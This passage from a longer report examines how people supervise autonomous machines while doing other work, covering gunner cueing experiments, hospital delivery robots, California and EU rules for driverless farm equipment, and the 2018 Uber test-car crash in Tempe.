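Gunnery and robot work both depend heavily on sight. Chen, in *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, tested whether vibration cues would help. Another twenty students wore a belt with eight small vibrating devices evenly around the waist. When an enemy appeared, the device on that side buzzed. As the student turned the gun's view, the buzzing moved around the belt, and when it reached the front, the enemy should have been in view. In some sessions, an icon on the screen also showed the enemy's direction. The cues were always right about enemies and never pointed to neutral targets.

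With these cues, students found over 84 percent of the enemies, many more than without them. They also found more targets with the steered robot, answered more of the crew questions correctly and rated their workload lower. Without cues, students with poor spatial ability steered the robot worse than the others, but with cues they caught up. The cues helped directly only with gunnery, but automating part of that primary task left students more attention for the robot. An employer who wants a robot better supervised might therefore try making the supervisor's other job easier.

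The students also found fewer neutral targets with cues, 28 percent compared with 45 percent without them. They had apparently stopped searching and were waiting for the belt to cue them. Chen treats this as over-reliance. It is also a reasonable way to divide attention if the cues never miss an enemy, but the gunner is then less likely to notice things the system was not built to detect.

### Missed targets and false alarms

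Real detection systems make mistakes, and their designers can usually reduce missed targets only by accepting more false alarms. In a second experiment, Chen gave 24 new students one of two cueing systems, each wrong on 8 of 20 occasions, and told them the cues were unreliable. Half the students had a system prone to false alarms, which cued all ten enemies and raised eight false alarms. The other half had a system prone to misses, which cued only two of the ten enemies and raised no false alarms.

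The two systems are equally reliable by that count, but they leave the gunner with different work. With the first, the gunner finds all ten enemies by checking all eighteen cues. With the second, a gunner who checks every cue finds only two enemies and has to search for the other eight without help.

Psychologists distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means taking no precautions while it is silent. One theory holds that false alarms reduce compliance and missed targets reduce reliance. Some earlier experiments found these separate effects, but in others false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Chen thought that differences between people might explain the conflict, so she measured the students' attentional control, which is the ability to focus and shift attention as tasks require. She used a questionnaire about situations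 such as switching between two tasks or concentrating in a noisy room, and divided the students at the median score.

Students with good attentional control behaved as the theory predicts. When the system gave many false alarms, they ignored some cues and so missed enemies it had correctly pointed out. When the system missed targets, they kept searching and found more enemies than it had pointed out. Their gunnery was about equally good in both cases.

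Students with poor attentional control did the reverse. They followed the cues from the false-alarm system and found about as many enemies as students with perfect cues had found in the earlier experiment. With the miss-prone system, they relied on cues that usually didn't come, and did very badly. They also missed more enemies when they had to steer the robot than when they only monitored it, while the performance of students with good attentional control changed little. The robot's results were similar. Students with poor attentional control found more targets with the false-alarm system, and those with good attentional control found more with the miss-prone one.

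Chen suggests that people who find it hard to juggle tasks hand over what they can to automation, while people who juggle well prefer to trust themselves. This would explain why good attentional control was no advantage with the false-alarm system. That system never missed an enemy, so the best strategy was to check every cue, and confident students didn't. Yet the two groups said they trusted the cues about equally. *An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes a separate study in which stated trust was also a poor guide. Participants trusted a robot that needed their consent more than one that decided alone, but they made worse decisions with the robot that needed consent. An employer probably can't find out who will over-rely on a robot's alarm just by asking them.

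Splitting the students by attentional control leaves only about six in each combination of group and system, and the split depends on their own opinion of how well they concentrate. Overall, gunnery in the second experiment did not differ significantly between the two systems. It was better with the false-alarm system only when Chen analysed the data together with part of the first experiment and left out the monitoring condition.

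Another experiment had a similar result and suggests a plausible reason for it. Barnes and colleagues describe RoboLeader, a software agent that helped one person reroute several robots while also searching for targets. People did better at the search when RoboLeader was prone to false alarms than when it was prone to misses. They could check a false alarm with a glance at the map, but when RoboLeader was prone to misses, they kept going back to the map in case something was wrong. As a result, they knew the map better but neglected the search. The harm a false alarm does therefore depends on how long it takes to check, and it would be much greater if the supervisor had to climb out of the vehicle to do so.

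It also depends on how common real targets are. Half of the occasions in Chen's experiment involved an enemy, so 10 of the 18 cues from the false-alarm system were correct. If only one occasion in a hundred involved an enemy and the system's error rates stayed the same, the gunner would get about 80 cues for each real enemy. Few people would keep checking them, whatever their attentional control. Barnes and colleagues therefore recommend systems that lean toward false alarms only if the alarms are easy to check and there are not too many of them.

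### Robots that report to a busy soldier

Messages from the robot compete with the gunner's primary task, unlike cues about the gunner's own surroundings, which help with it. Barber, Abich and colleagues (2018) studied such messages in *Soldier–Robot Team Communication* with 29 officer candidates at Fort Benning, Georgia, who played soldiers on foot. A simulation moved them through the streets of a Middle Eastern town while they clicked on enemy soldiers and armed civilians among the passers-by. A robot was travelling out of sight through another part of the town.

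In one part of the experiment, the robot asked every 15 to 20 seconds which way to go around an obstacle or which building to watch. Each question came with a view from the robot's camera beside an aerial picture. The soldiers took 3.8 to 5.1 seconds to answer on average, depending on the type of question and the design of the display. The designs did not differ significantly in speed, but they did in accuracy. Soldiers answered 72 percent of questions correctly when arrows showed the whole of each possible route, compared with 55 percent when short arrows showed only the direction. Workload was low with both designs, but higher with the longer arrows (16.4 compared with 13.3 on a scale of 0 to 100).

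With three of the four designs, soldiers who answered more slowly reported a higher workload (correlations of 0.43 to 0.49). The correlations don't show which caused the other. Answering slowly may make the work feel harder, or soldiers who find the work hard may take longer to answer.

The simulation paused whenever a question appeared and resumed only after the soldier answered. The response times therefore measure how long it took to understand the question and choose an answer. They don't include the time a busy soldier would need to notice the question or finish something else first, and they can't measure how much answering would interfere with the soldier's lookout. Answering all 32 questions took about 2 minutes and 20 seconds. If the simulation had kept running, the soldiers would have spent that time looking at the robot's display instead of the street. Even with the pauses, four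 of them complained about being distracted from their main task.

In another part of the experiment, the scene kept moving and the robot sent a report only on request. The soldiers could ask for a picture or a text summary of the threats around the robot, and new information was available every ten seconds. Barber and colleagues varied the difficulty of the lookout task by showing 15, 30 or 60 people per minute. The soldiers requested an average of 11.7 reports per route at 15 people per minute and 12.9 at 30, but only 9.2 at 60. Given the average length of a route, they requested about one report every 11 or 12 seconds at the two slower rates and one every 15 seconds at the fastest. Barber and colleagues conclude that a robot should vary how often it reports depending on how busy the soldier is, instead of following a fixed schedule.

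The drop at the fastest rate supports this, but the frequencies are weak evidence of how often soldiers want to hear from a robot. The soldiers also had to judge whether the robot's route was safe, and had been told to call it unsafe after three unsafe reports in a row. That rule gave them good reason to ask nearly as often as the software allowed. A soldier who only needed to know that the robot was still moving might ask far less often.

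Soldiers who requested more reports were also better at judging whether their own route was safe, even though one would expect the robot to distract them. Barber and colleagues suggest that these soldiers were more engaged overall. The soldiers showed no clear preference between text and pictures. Seventeen of the 29 mostly chose text, twelve mostly chose pictures, and all but four used both.

### Students, simulators and short sessions

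Most of the gunnery evidence comes from students who had trained for a couple of hours. Joyner would have preferred soldiers, and Barber and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of participants matters. They based the difficulty of their lookout task on earlier work with undergraduates, but their officer candidates found even the fastest rate undemanding and still spotted 88 percent of the threats. Likewise, managing a robot might cause an experienced gunner to miss fewer targets than it causes a student to miss.

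Conditions in a real tank could make the loss larger, however. Joyner's robot screen was bigger than the one she expected a tank to have, and her simulator did not reproduce the noise and fatigue of a crew's work. Missing an enemy also had no consequences. She calls gunnery the primary task but does not mention telling the students to put it first, whereas a gunner under fire would surely do so without being told.

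The rate of events also matters. Her students met a gunnery target about every 45 seconds, so the robot and the gunnery competed for their attention almost constantly. On a quiet patrol the two would compete far less often, but people are worse at detecting rare signals, so each target might be easier to miss. We therefore can't simply apply the 27 percent loss to a patrol. The ranking of the three kinds of robot work is more likely to hold. Chen's second group of students also did their best gunnery when they only had to monitor the robot. Joyner reports that in 2003 field trials of the real vehicle that the simulated robot was modelled on, workload also rose when the operator had to intervene.

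The semi-autonomous robot in these experiments stopped at planned points and signaled for attention with a sound. The researchers measured how well people shared their time between two jobs, and did not test whether a gunner would notice a robot stuck in a ditch. In Chen's second experiment the cues failed on 8 of 20 occasions, but she had warned the students to expect failures. A gunner whose cues missed only one enemy in a thousand would have no such warning and very little reason to keep searching.

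## Hospital and farm robots supervised by people with other work

Hospitals and farms can put off deciding who will supervise a robot, while a tank crew has to decide which soldier will run it. They can wait because their robots work by themselves and are bought to save people time. A delivery robot saves hospital staff a walk, and a driverless sprayer lets a farmer spend the day harvesting. Some of the time saved is then spent looking after the robot.

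### A delivery robot on two kinds of ward

TUG, a box-shaped robot made by Aethon, carries medicines and other supplies around hospitals. It finds its own way along corridors and through lifts, and announces when a delivery has arrived. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, studied how the staff of one hospital got on with an autonomous delivery robot. They used ethnography, which means studying people at their ordinary work, whereas Joyner gave her student gunners set tasks. Ethnography can reveal chores that nobody would have thought to include in a laboratory test, but it is less good at showing how often something happens.

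Reactions to the robot differed sharply between the hospital's medical units and its post-partum units, which care for mothers after a birth. A post-natal worker called the robot “my buddy”, while staff on the oncology ward found it extremely annoying, according to *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post about the research.

Mutlu and Forlizzi trace the difference to the patients, whose needs shape how each unit works. Staff in the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions. Heavy traffic and clutter in the robot's path caused breakdowns, and staff felt that the robot's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Post-partum staff fitted the robot into their routine. According to Boinot's summary of the study, *A robot as a co-worker?*, critical situations were rarer in the post-partum unit and people had fewer tasks to handle at once. A maintenance worker there did not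 have to transport patients and was always available to load linen onto the robot.

Boinot concludes that designers should fit a robot to the working culture of the unit that will use it. But the oncology unit may have complained simply because, unlike the post-natal unit, it had no maintenance worker free to look after the robot. The study can't separate the two explanations, because the units also differed in patients, workload, social life and use of space. A hospital could test this by giving an oncology ward a similar worker for a few weeks and seeing whether the complaints stop.

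Clutter and busy staff also make each other's effects worse. Suppose that freeing a stuck robot takes one minute on any ward. In quiet corridors, the robot drives for an hour between stops and someone reaches it within two minutes, so it is moving for 60 minutes out of every 63, or 95 percent of the time. In crowded corridors, it stops after ten minutes and waits ten more while a nurse finishes with a patient, so it is moving for 10 minutes out of every 21, or 48 percent of the time. Staff on the busy ward spend three times as large a share of their time freeing the robot, yet it drives about half as much. These figures are invented, but they show how staff on two wards could have opposite but accurate opinions of the same robot.

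A robot may save one person a walk to the pharmacy but interrupt someone else. Hospitals can overlook this when they measure the benefits. By 2011 one academic medical centre that used TUG had shortened the time between checking a medicine and delivering it, but that measurement doesn't count the minutes that ward staff spend on the robot.

### Work that nobody had been given

Much of the work a delivery robot needs doesn't look like supervision. Someone has to load it before a run, move any trolley blocking the corridor, and get it going again if it stops altogether. When it announces its arrival, someone has to leave their own work to unload it. Someone also has to notice if it never arrives, which is probably the hardest part because there is no announcement to alert them.

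Each of these tasks may take only a minute, so they are easily left out of everyone's job description. Whoever is nearest then has to do them, but a porter who passes a stuck robot can reasonably assume that somebody else is dealing with it, and so can other people who pass.

The oncology staff seem to have noticed the robot easily, but they minded being interrupted, and it could not detect whether it had come at a good time. A nurse who hears the announcement and stays with her patient is right to put her primary task first. Making the robot louder would only annoy her more. A robot that waited quietly, or a colleague assigned to unload it, would help her more.

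Some hospitals have assigned supervision of the robots to a particular person. In one Danish hospital, a technical manager formed one team with the mobile robots and the laboratory technicians formed another. The technicians depended heavily on the manager in their daily work. Cooperation relied on clearly divided responsibilities, simple and well-defined tasks, and immediate help when something went wrong. The surroundings also had to suit the robots, even in the basement of a Danish hospital where robots had taken over heavy transport from kitchen staff and porters. People there expected more of the robots than they could do.

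A technical manager can't be in the building at all hours, so a hospital may prefer to have the manufacturer's staff handle faults remotely, much as robotaxi companies do for their cars. Remote staff can fix problems that need only a command, such as restarting a robot that has lost its position. They can't unload medicines or push a bed out of the corridor, so for those jobs they would still have to ring the ward and interrupt a nurse.

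### Supervising a tractor from somewhere else

A robot that stops in a hospital corridor will soon be in somebody's way, but a tractor that stops in a large field may go unnoticed, so it has to send an alert to a phone or a screen in another vehicle. In *Determining the Importance of Real-Time Visual Information for the Remote Supervision*, Panfilov (2017) called the farm automation of the time "supervised autonomy" because a person was still involved.

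The Californian company Monarch Tractor makes an electric tractor that can work with or without a driver. According to The Robot Report, the tractor monitors its surroundings with cameras, and when it has to stop for safety, it also cuts power to the mower or other tool it drives. Monarch asked California for permission to run the tractor without a driver. According to an evaluation by staff of the state's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, the company proposed that the tractor would stay within a set boundary, carry emergency stop buttons, and come to a full stop before any person was within 7 feet (2.1 m) of it.

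A tractor moving at 5 miles per hour covers 7 feet in about one second. Nobody can take out a phone, understand the picture and press a button in that time, so the tractor has to make emergency stops by itself, and the farmer mostly makes decisions afterwards.

Suppose a farmer is driving a combine harvester when a driverless sprayer stops two fields away, and her phone shows something pale lying in the crop. If she can see that it's a plastic bag, she can let the sprayer carry on. If the picture isn't clear enough to rule out a person, she has to stop the harvest and drive over, or leave the sprayer standing until she has time. A better camera could save her the trip, which would probably take far longer than looking at the phone.

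Other faults don't stop the machine. A sprayer with a blocked nozzle can drive normally and leave a strip of the field unsprayed, just as the survey boat kept to its lines while its sonar recorded nothing. A driver on board might notice this by looking around. Edet and Mann (2020), in *Visual Information Requirements for Remotely Supervised Autonomous Agricultural Machines*, observed a sprayer operator at work and identified nine zones he looked at. He spent only 39 percent of his time looking at the zone ahead of the sprayer, so a single forward-facing camera would leave out most of what he looked at. But he may not have needed to see all of it, and he was only one operator.

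Edet and Mann work at the University of Manitoba in Canada, where researchers have studied the remote supervision of farm machines for years. In another experiment there, people looked for frisbees in a camera's view of a field. The preferred camera position was 1.5 m above the ground at an angle of 30 degrees. People rated a height of 2.0 m just as well for seeing objects in the field, but preferred 1.5 m for identifying them. The angle did not significantly affect how hard the frisbees were to detect and interpret.

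These results help a supervisor who is already looking at the screen, but the farmer in the combine first needs a warning that makes her look. *Perception of bimodal warning cues during remote supervision of autonomous agricultural machines* (Ezeagba, Glazebrook and Mann, 2025) tested warnings on 25 people in a simulation of an autonomous sprayer. Each warning combined a visual signal with either a sound or a touch cue. The experimenters played tractor noise to represent supervision from inside the field and kept the room quiet to represent supervision from nearby. They measured how quickly people responded and how noticeable the warnings were.

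In the quiet room, people responded faster to the warning with touch. With tractor noise, response speed did not differ significantly between the two warnings, and neither did noticeability. Participants said they preferred touch, and Ezeagba and colleagues recommend it.

Touch had a smaller advantage over sound in noise than in quiet, which is unexpected because an engine can drown out a sound but not a buzz against the skin. Perhaps the noise distracted people enough to slow their response to both warnings, or the sound was loud enough to hear over the engine. With 25 participants, the experiment could also have missed a real difference. Chen's gunners did much better with a vibrating belt, but the belt also indicated where to look, so that result doesn't establish which warning device a farmer should carry.

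Ezeagba and colleagues measured only perception, the first level of situation awareness, and not what a supervisor does next. People in a simulation also have good reason to expect a warning. In real work, they might respond more slowly to a phone that has buzzed all morning with messages and weather forecasts.

### California's operator at the controls

A 1977 California regulation requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to “have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls”, as quoted in Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation*. The rule applies to driverless tractors and sprayers, and even to carts that carry trays of grapes. According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, the state adopted it to prevent rollovers and to stop drivers from jumping off moving machines, both of which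 had killed and injured field workers.

The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Petition File No. 571 Board Staff Review* (2019) describes the rule's exception for an operator on foot. The operator must be within 10 feet (3 m) of the controls, with nothing to climb over to reach them, and the machine may go no faster than 2 miles per hour. At that speed the machine takes about 3.4 seconds to travel 10 feet, so an attentive operator has a fair chance of reaching the brake.

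The rule keeps someone close enough to act but doesn't ensure that they pay attention. A driver whose tractor steers itself by satellite can sit in the cab all day with little to do, like the plant operators Bainbridge described, and the farm saves no labour.

Manufacturers have petitioned twice to change the rule. Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, enforces it, but only the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board can rewrite it. According to the board's proposed decision on the first petition, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM) argued that its members' machines would need to work close to people and that the rule would prevent their intended use. The board's staff said such machines come in almost limitless forms, citing a robotic milker on a dairy farm as an example. The Mendocino Voice quotes Cal/OSHA as finding a “dearth of empirical study” on the machines'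 safety. The board denied the petition in 2019.

In its *Petition for Updated Regulations Related to Operation of Agricultural Equipment* (2021), Monarch Tractor asked the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board to allow tractors with no one at the controls under strict safety conditions. The company already had a temporary experimental variance, which is permission to depart from the rule for a trial. Precision Farming Dealer (2022) reports that Monarch had more than 1,300 operating hours without an accident, and that the board rejected the petition four to three in June 2022. The board's proposed decision found the data too limited to show that the tractor was as safe as one with a human operator.

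The board was right about the data. Monarch's trial ran for 1,300 hours without an accident. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, that result is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate as high as one accident in about 430 hours, or just under eleven forty-hour weeks. The true rate could be far lower, but the trial was too short to establish that.

Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California* reports a different objection from several board members, who criticised Monarch for running a year-long trial without involving farmworker unions or labour advocates. Workers near a tractor may know things its log doesn't show, such as whether it stops so often that people start to walk around it without looking.

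### Four proposals and a shortage of data

In 2024 Cal/OSHA clarified that driverless machines could work if no workers were in the zone of danger, which in practice means empty fields. Somebody still has to know that the field is empty, and a farm with several crews may not have assigned anyone that extra job.

The board also set up an advisory committee of growers, manufacturers, unions, academics and regulators. It met three times and saw a demonstration in Salinas. The board's staff then presented four options, according to Agri-Pulse. The last column of the table below gives an interpretation of each.

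| Option | What it would require | Whose attention it would rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Small machines only | Only light, low-powered, slow machines may work in fields with people | Little from anyone, because the machine can do less harm |
| Watched testing | A safety driver or nearby observer during tests | A person assigned to watch |
| Approval in advance | Cal/OSHA reviews each machine before commercial use, and users promptly report accidents and near misses | Mainly the reviewers', before the machine goes to work |
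| No new rule | The 1977 rule stays, with variances case by case | The operator's, unless the state grants a variance |

Farm groups and technology companies disliked the first three. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau, which represents farmers, called the current rule absurd because similar machines already run without a rider in the state's parks and along its roadsides. Michael Miiller of the state's winegrape growers warned that hundreds of applications would overwhelm Cal/OSHA. The investor Connie Bowen said that young companies, which raise money for about 18 months at a time, would fail if they had to wait a year for a permit. The farm groups and companies also argued that the rule keeps workers in danger, since taking the driver off a tractor removes the risk of being crushed in a rollover, and autonomous sprayers keep people away from pesticides.

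Labour representatives wanted evidence first, and Rob Carrion of Operating Engineers Local Union No. 3, a committee member, called for more information on incidents and near misses. Hampton (2025), in *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors*, reported that jobs are a concern as well as safety. John Shutske, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and other safety experts favoured combining several protections, including design standards, near-miss recorders, fenced-off areas defined by satellite position, notices to workers, and a final test of any model that would work near people.

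Both sides can cite the shortage of data. The committee found almost no figures on injuries from autonomous tractors anywhere, largely because accident reports don't distinguish them from ordinary tractors. Miiller proposed letting the machines run for an interim period while California collects its own figures. That period would show how safe the machines are around workers only if someone recorded near misses and the hours worked with people nearby. The farm groups have good reason to accept that condition.

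Tim Bucher, chief executive of Agtonomy, which makes software for autonomous farm equipment, told the Cal-OSHA Reporter (2025) that artificial intelligence now controls machines at least as well as a person does and “should be considered an operator”. If it drives that well, his argument has some force for driving. But an operator at the controls also notices when something has gone wrong with the machine, and software may fail to detect its own fault. Someone would still have to watch for faults, even if only from a distance.

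The board's chair, Joe Alioto, said that no decision would come soon. In December 2025, AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025) reported that the board had signalled a “reset”. By February 2026, farm groups and manufacturers had taken their case to the governor's office and legislative leaders, according to the California Farm Bureau's *Agricultural Technology* (2026). A new rule was still to come when The Mendocino Voice covered a field day for autonomous machines held that June.

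### The European supervisory function

European Union law will soon recognise remote supervisors of autonomous machines. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive that provided for a driver or operator responsible for a machine's movement. The new regulation adds autonomous mobile machinery, which can carry out its essential safety functions within its working area without constant interaction with an operator. It also adds a supervisory function, defined as “remote non permanent surveillance” through a device that receives information or alerts and can give the machine limited orders.

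“Non permanent” means that the supervisor may look away, so the machine must alert them to present or imminent situations that are dangerous or unforeseen and need their intervention. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. The control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while carrying out such an order. The machine must also work inside a protected enclosure, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or both if the risks require it.

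Some of the wording is badly suited to busy supervisors. The European Union allows remote orders only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly. Read literally, this includes the order to stop, so a farmer whose video had frozen would not be allowed to stop her sprayer by phone. The rule is presumably meant to prevent people from starting machines they can't see, and it would be clearer if it treated stopping separately.

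The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. This ensures that the device is working, but not that anyone is looking at it. A farmer driving a combine with the phone in her pocket would seem to comply, and the section on the supervisory function sets no time limit for responding to an alert. The regulation is stricter about remote-controlled machines, which must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. It would be sensible for autonomous machines to stop in a similar way when nobody acknowledges an alert.

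European manufacturers have contested other parts of the regulation. CEMA, the European farm machinery association, published a joint appeal, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), which seeks more time on cybersecurity and does not concern the supervisory function. In 2026, lawmakers also moved machinery to a different part of the EU's AI Act so that the act and the regulation would not overlap, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* confirms that the regulation's starting date stayed the same.

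The European and Californian rules cover slightly different machines. The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes farm tractors that fall under the EU's separate tractor law, but it covers machinery mounted on them. A purpose-built weeding robot would therefore probably need a supervisory function, while a driverless version of an ordinary tractor might not. The regulation's definition of autonomous mobile machinery also appears to include a hospital's delivery robot, since it isn't limited to farms.

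California's rule and the Machinery Regulation also bind different people. California's rule governs the workplace, so the employer has to put an operator on the machine. The Machinery Regulation governs what manufacturers may sell and leaves member states free to make their own rules to protect workers who use the machines. A manufacturer can supply a device that receives alerts, but can't decide which nurse or farmhand will carry it, or what other work that person will have to interrupt to respond.

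## Test-car and drone operators whose only job is to watch

An employer could relieve the nurse or the farmhand of supervising the machine by hiring someone only to watch it. Developers of self-driving cars do this when they test on public roads, and military drone crews come close to it on long missions. The fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how supervision can fail even when watching is the primary task.

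### The drive in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road with no crosswalk nearby. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the drive from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile (18 km) test route.

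Uber required the operator to watch the road and the driving system, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. She had to take over in an emergency and note unusual events on a tablet. She had trained for three weeks and completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Nobody had ever reprimanded her, and she had earned a reward for her work in the last quarter of 2017.

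During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the first lap, on the same road where the crash later happened. At that road's limit of 45 miles per hour, a car travels more than 500 m in that time. In the last three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

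She told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log shows no input from her in the last 19 minutes.

| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classed her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
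| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between “vehicle” and “other” | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed her as “other”, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second pause before any braking | Looked up about a second before impact |
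| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Began to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The system had detected Herzberg in good time but could not predict her path correctly. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, and it could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane. Uber had added the one-second pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, and by then it couldn't. The design left such cases to the operator but did not alert her when the pause began.

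The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Police later drove the same car slowly toward an officer in similar dark clothing, and the driver could see her from 637 feet (194 m) away.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If an alert had sounded when the radar first detected Herzberg, a three-second response would have left her just enough time to stop. But the system didn't yet treat Herzberg as a hazard, and alerts for every object beside the car's path would sound constantly.

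### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The vigilance decrement explains her inattention less well, because her attention seems to have been divided from the start and so can't simply have worn out. She put the phone in the console about 15 minutes before setting out, and the 26.5-second look came only about 15 minutes after she reached the public road.

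The investigators concluded that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little about complacency, all because of an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors they listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have affected, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing.

Every Uber test car had a camera facing the driver's seat, so the company could have checked how its operators behaved. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible offence. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber found that 18 operators had broken its phone ban. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash, so her clean record is little evidence of how she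 worked.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other noted events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, so watching was no longer the operator's only job. This allowed Uber to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that the change came less than five months before the crash, and that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. The NTSB found that removing the second person increased the demands on the driver, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The change also removed someone who might have seen a hazard or reminded the driver of her duties.

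Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019 prosecutors in Yavapai County, Arizona, found no basis for charging Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Whether that division of blame was fair depends partly on what else could have prevented the crash. The operator had broken a clear rule, and an attentive person in her seat would probably have saved Herzberg. But the Volvo also came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the two systems might send conflicting commands to the brakes. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The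 simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they may overstate how well the braking would have worked. Uber's engineers and Volvo solved the interference after the crash by changing a radar frequency, which suggests they could have done so earlier. Either an attentive operator or automatic braking might have been enough to save Herzberg, and Uber had far more time than the operator did to consider what would happen if one of them failed.

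### Four hours with almost nothing to do

A single crash can't show how common such inattention is or whether it always does harm. Military drone crews also watch automated vehicles for hours. According to MIT News, an operator, often an experienced fighter pilot, may watch one house for most of a shift that can last up to 12 hours.

*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes a disagreement about why people become inattentive when they monitor automation. One side attributes the decline in attention over time, called the vigilance decrement, largely to dull laboratory displays that give people no sense of control. Real workplaces might avoid those conditions. The other side, associated with the psychologist Joel Warm, argues that attention is likely to suffer even with a good display, because automation itself moves people from acting to monitoring. If the second view is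 right, a better display would not have solved Uber's problem with inattentive test-car operators.

Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested people in a four-hour simulation. Each participant supervised several uncrewed vehicles while software made the schedule, sometimes imperfectly. Depending on the condition, the system needed input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants spent almost half the time distracted, and their ability to stay focused declined over the session. However, they generally reacted faster to events generated by the system as the session went on, which practice may explain.

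The best performer paid attention for most of the session. The second best scored only 1 percent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. He periodically switched his attention and gave the automation just enough help when necessary. Four of the top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. Smithsonian Magazine reports that distracted high scorers read books, fetched snacks or checked their phones, which sounds much like the drive in Tempe.

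It is uncertain exactly how much of the time the second-best performer was distracted. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, by Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues from the same laboratory, puts it at about 45 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best performer. Both figures support the claim that people can be distracted and still score well, but they don't show that distraction helps. Other people may have been just as distracted and scored badly.

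Distraction did little harm here because the vehicles could usually wait. The risk depends on how long each spell of inattention lasts compared with the time available to respond. Suppose an operator repeatedly looks away for d seconds and then watches for r seconds, and a hazard that appears at a random moment must be noticed within w seconds. If one look is enough to notice a hazard, the operator catches every one when d is no longer than w, and misses a share equal to (d − w) / (d + r) when d is longer.

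An operator who repeatedly looks away for two seconds and back for four will catch every hazard that must be noticed within three seconds. One who looks away for six seconds and back for twelve spends the same third of the time looking away but will miss a sixth of those hazards. In the drone simulation, the system might need nothing for half an hour, so a participant could read several pages and still return in time. On the road in Tempe, looking away for five seconds was already too long. A way of dividing attention between a drone and a book, however skilful, can't be carried over to a car.

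The scores also measured how well people completed a mission. People lost points for missing a target, so someone could have an occasional long lapse and still average well. The average is much less useful for judging someone who is guarding against one fatal mistake in thousands of miles.

### Shorter shifts and a second person

Before the crash, Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving a day, with a break after at most 4.5 hours. Afterwards it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Breaks can help, as Klein and Feltmate's review found, but detection starts to decline within the first half hour, well before the new rules require a break. The Tempe operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes, so the new rules would not have required her to stop. Under the four-hour limit, a car in use for eight hours needs at least two people to take turns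 in the seat.

Uber also went back to putting two people in each car when it resumed testing in December 2018. The person in the driver's seat only watched the road and took over if necessary, while the other noted events and also kept watch. The NTSB welcomed this change and the new monitoring of operators' gaze, but said only that these measures began to address the problem. Nobody compared crews of one and two on the same route. A second person busy with a laptop might also have missed Herzberg, but would probably have noticed the operator looking at her phone for a third of the trip. Using two people means paying two wages per car, which Uber had avoided by switching to one operator.

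### Gaze monitoring

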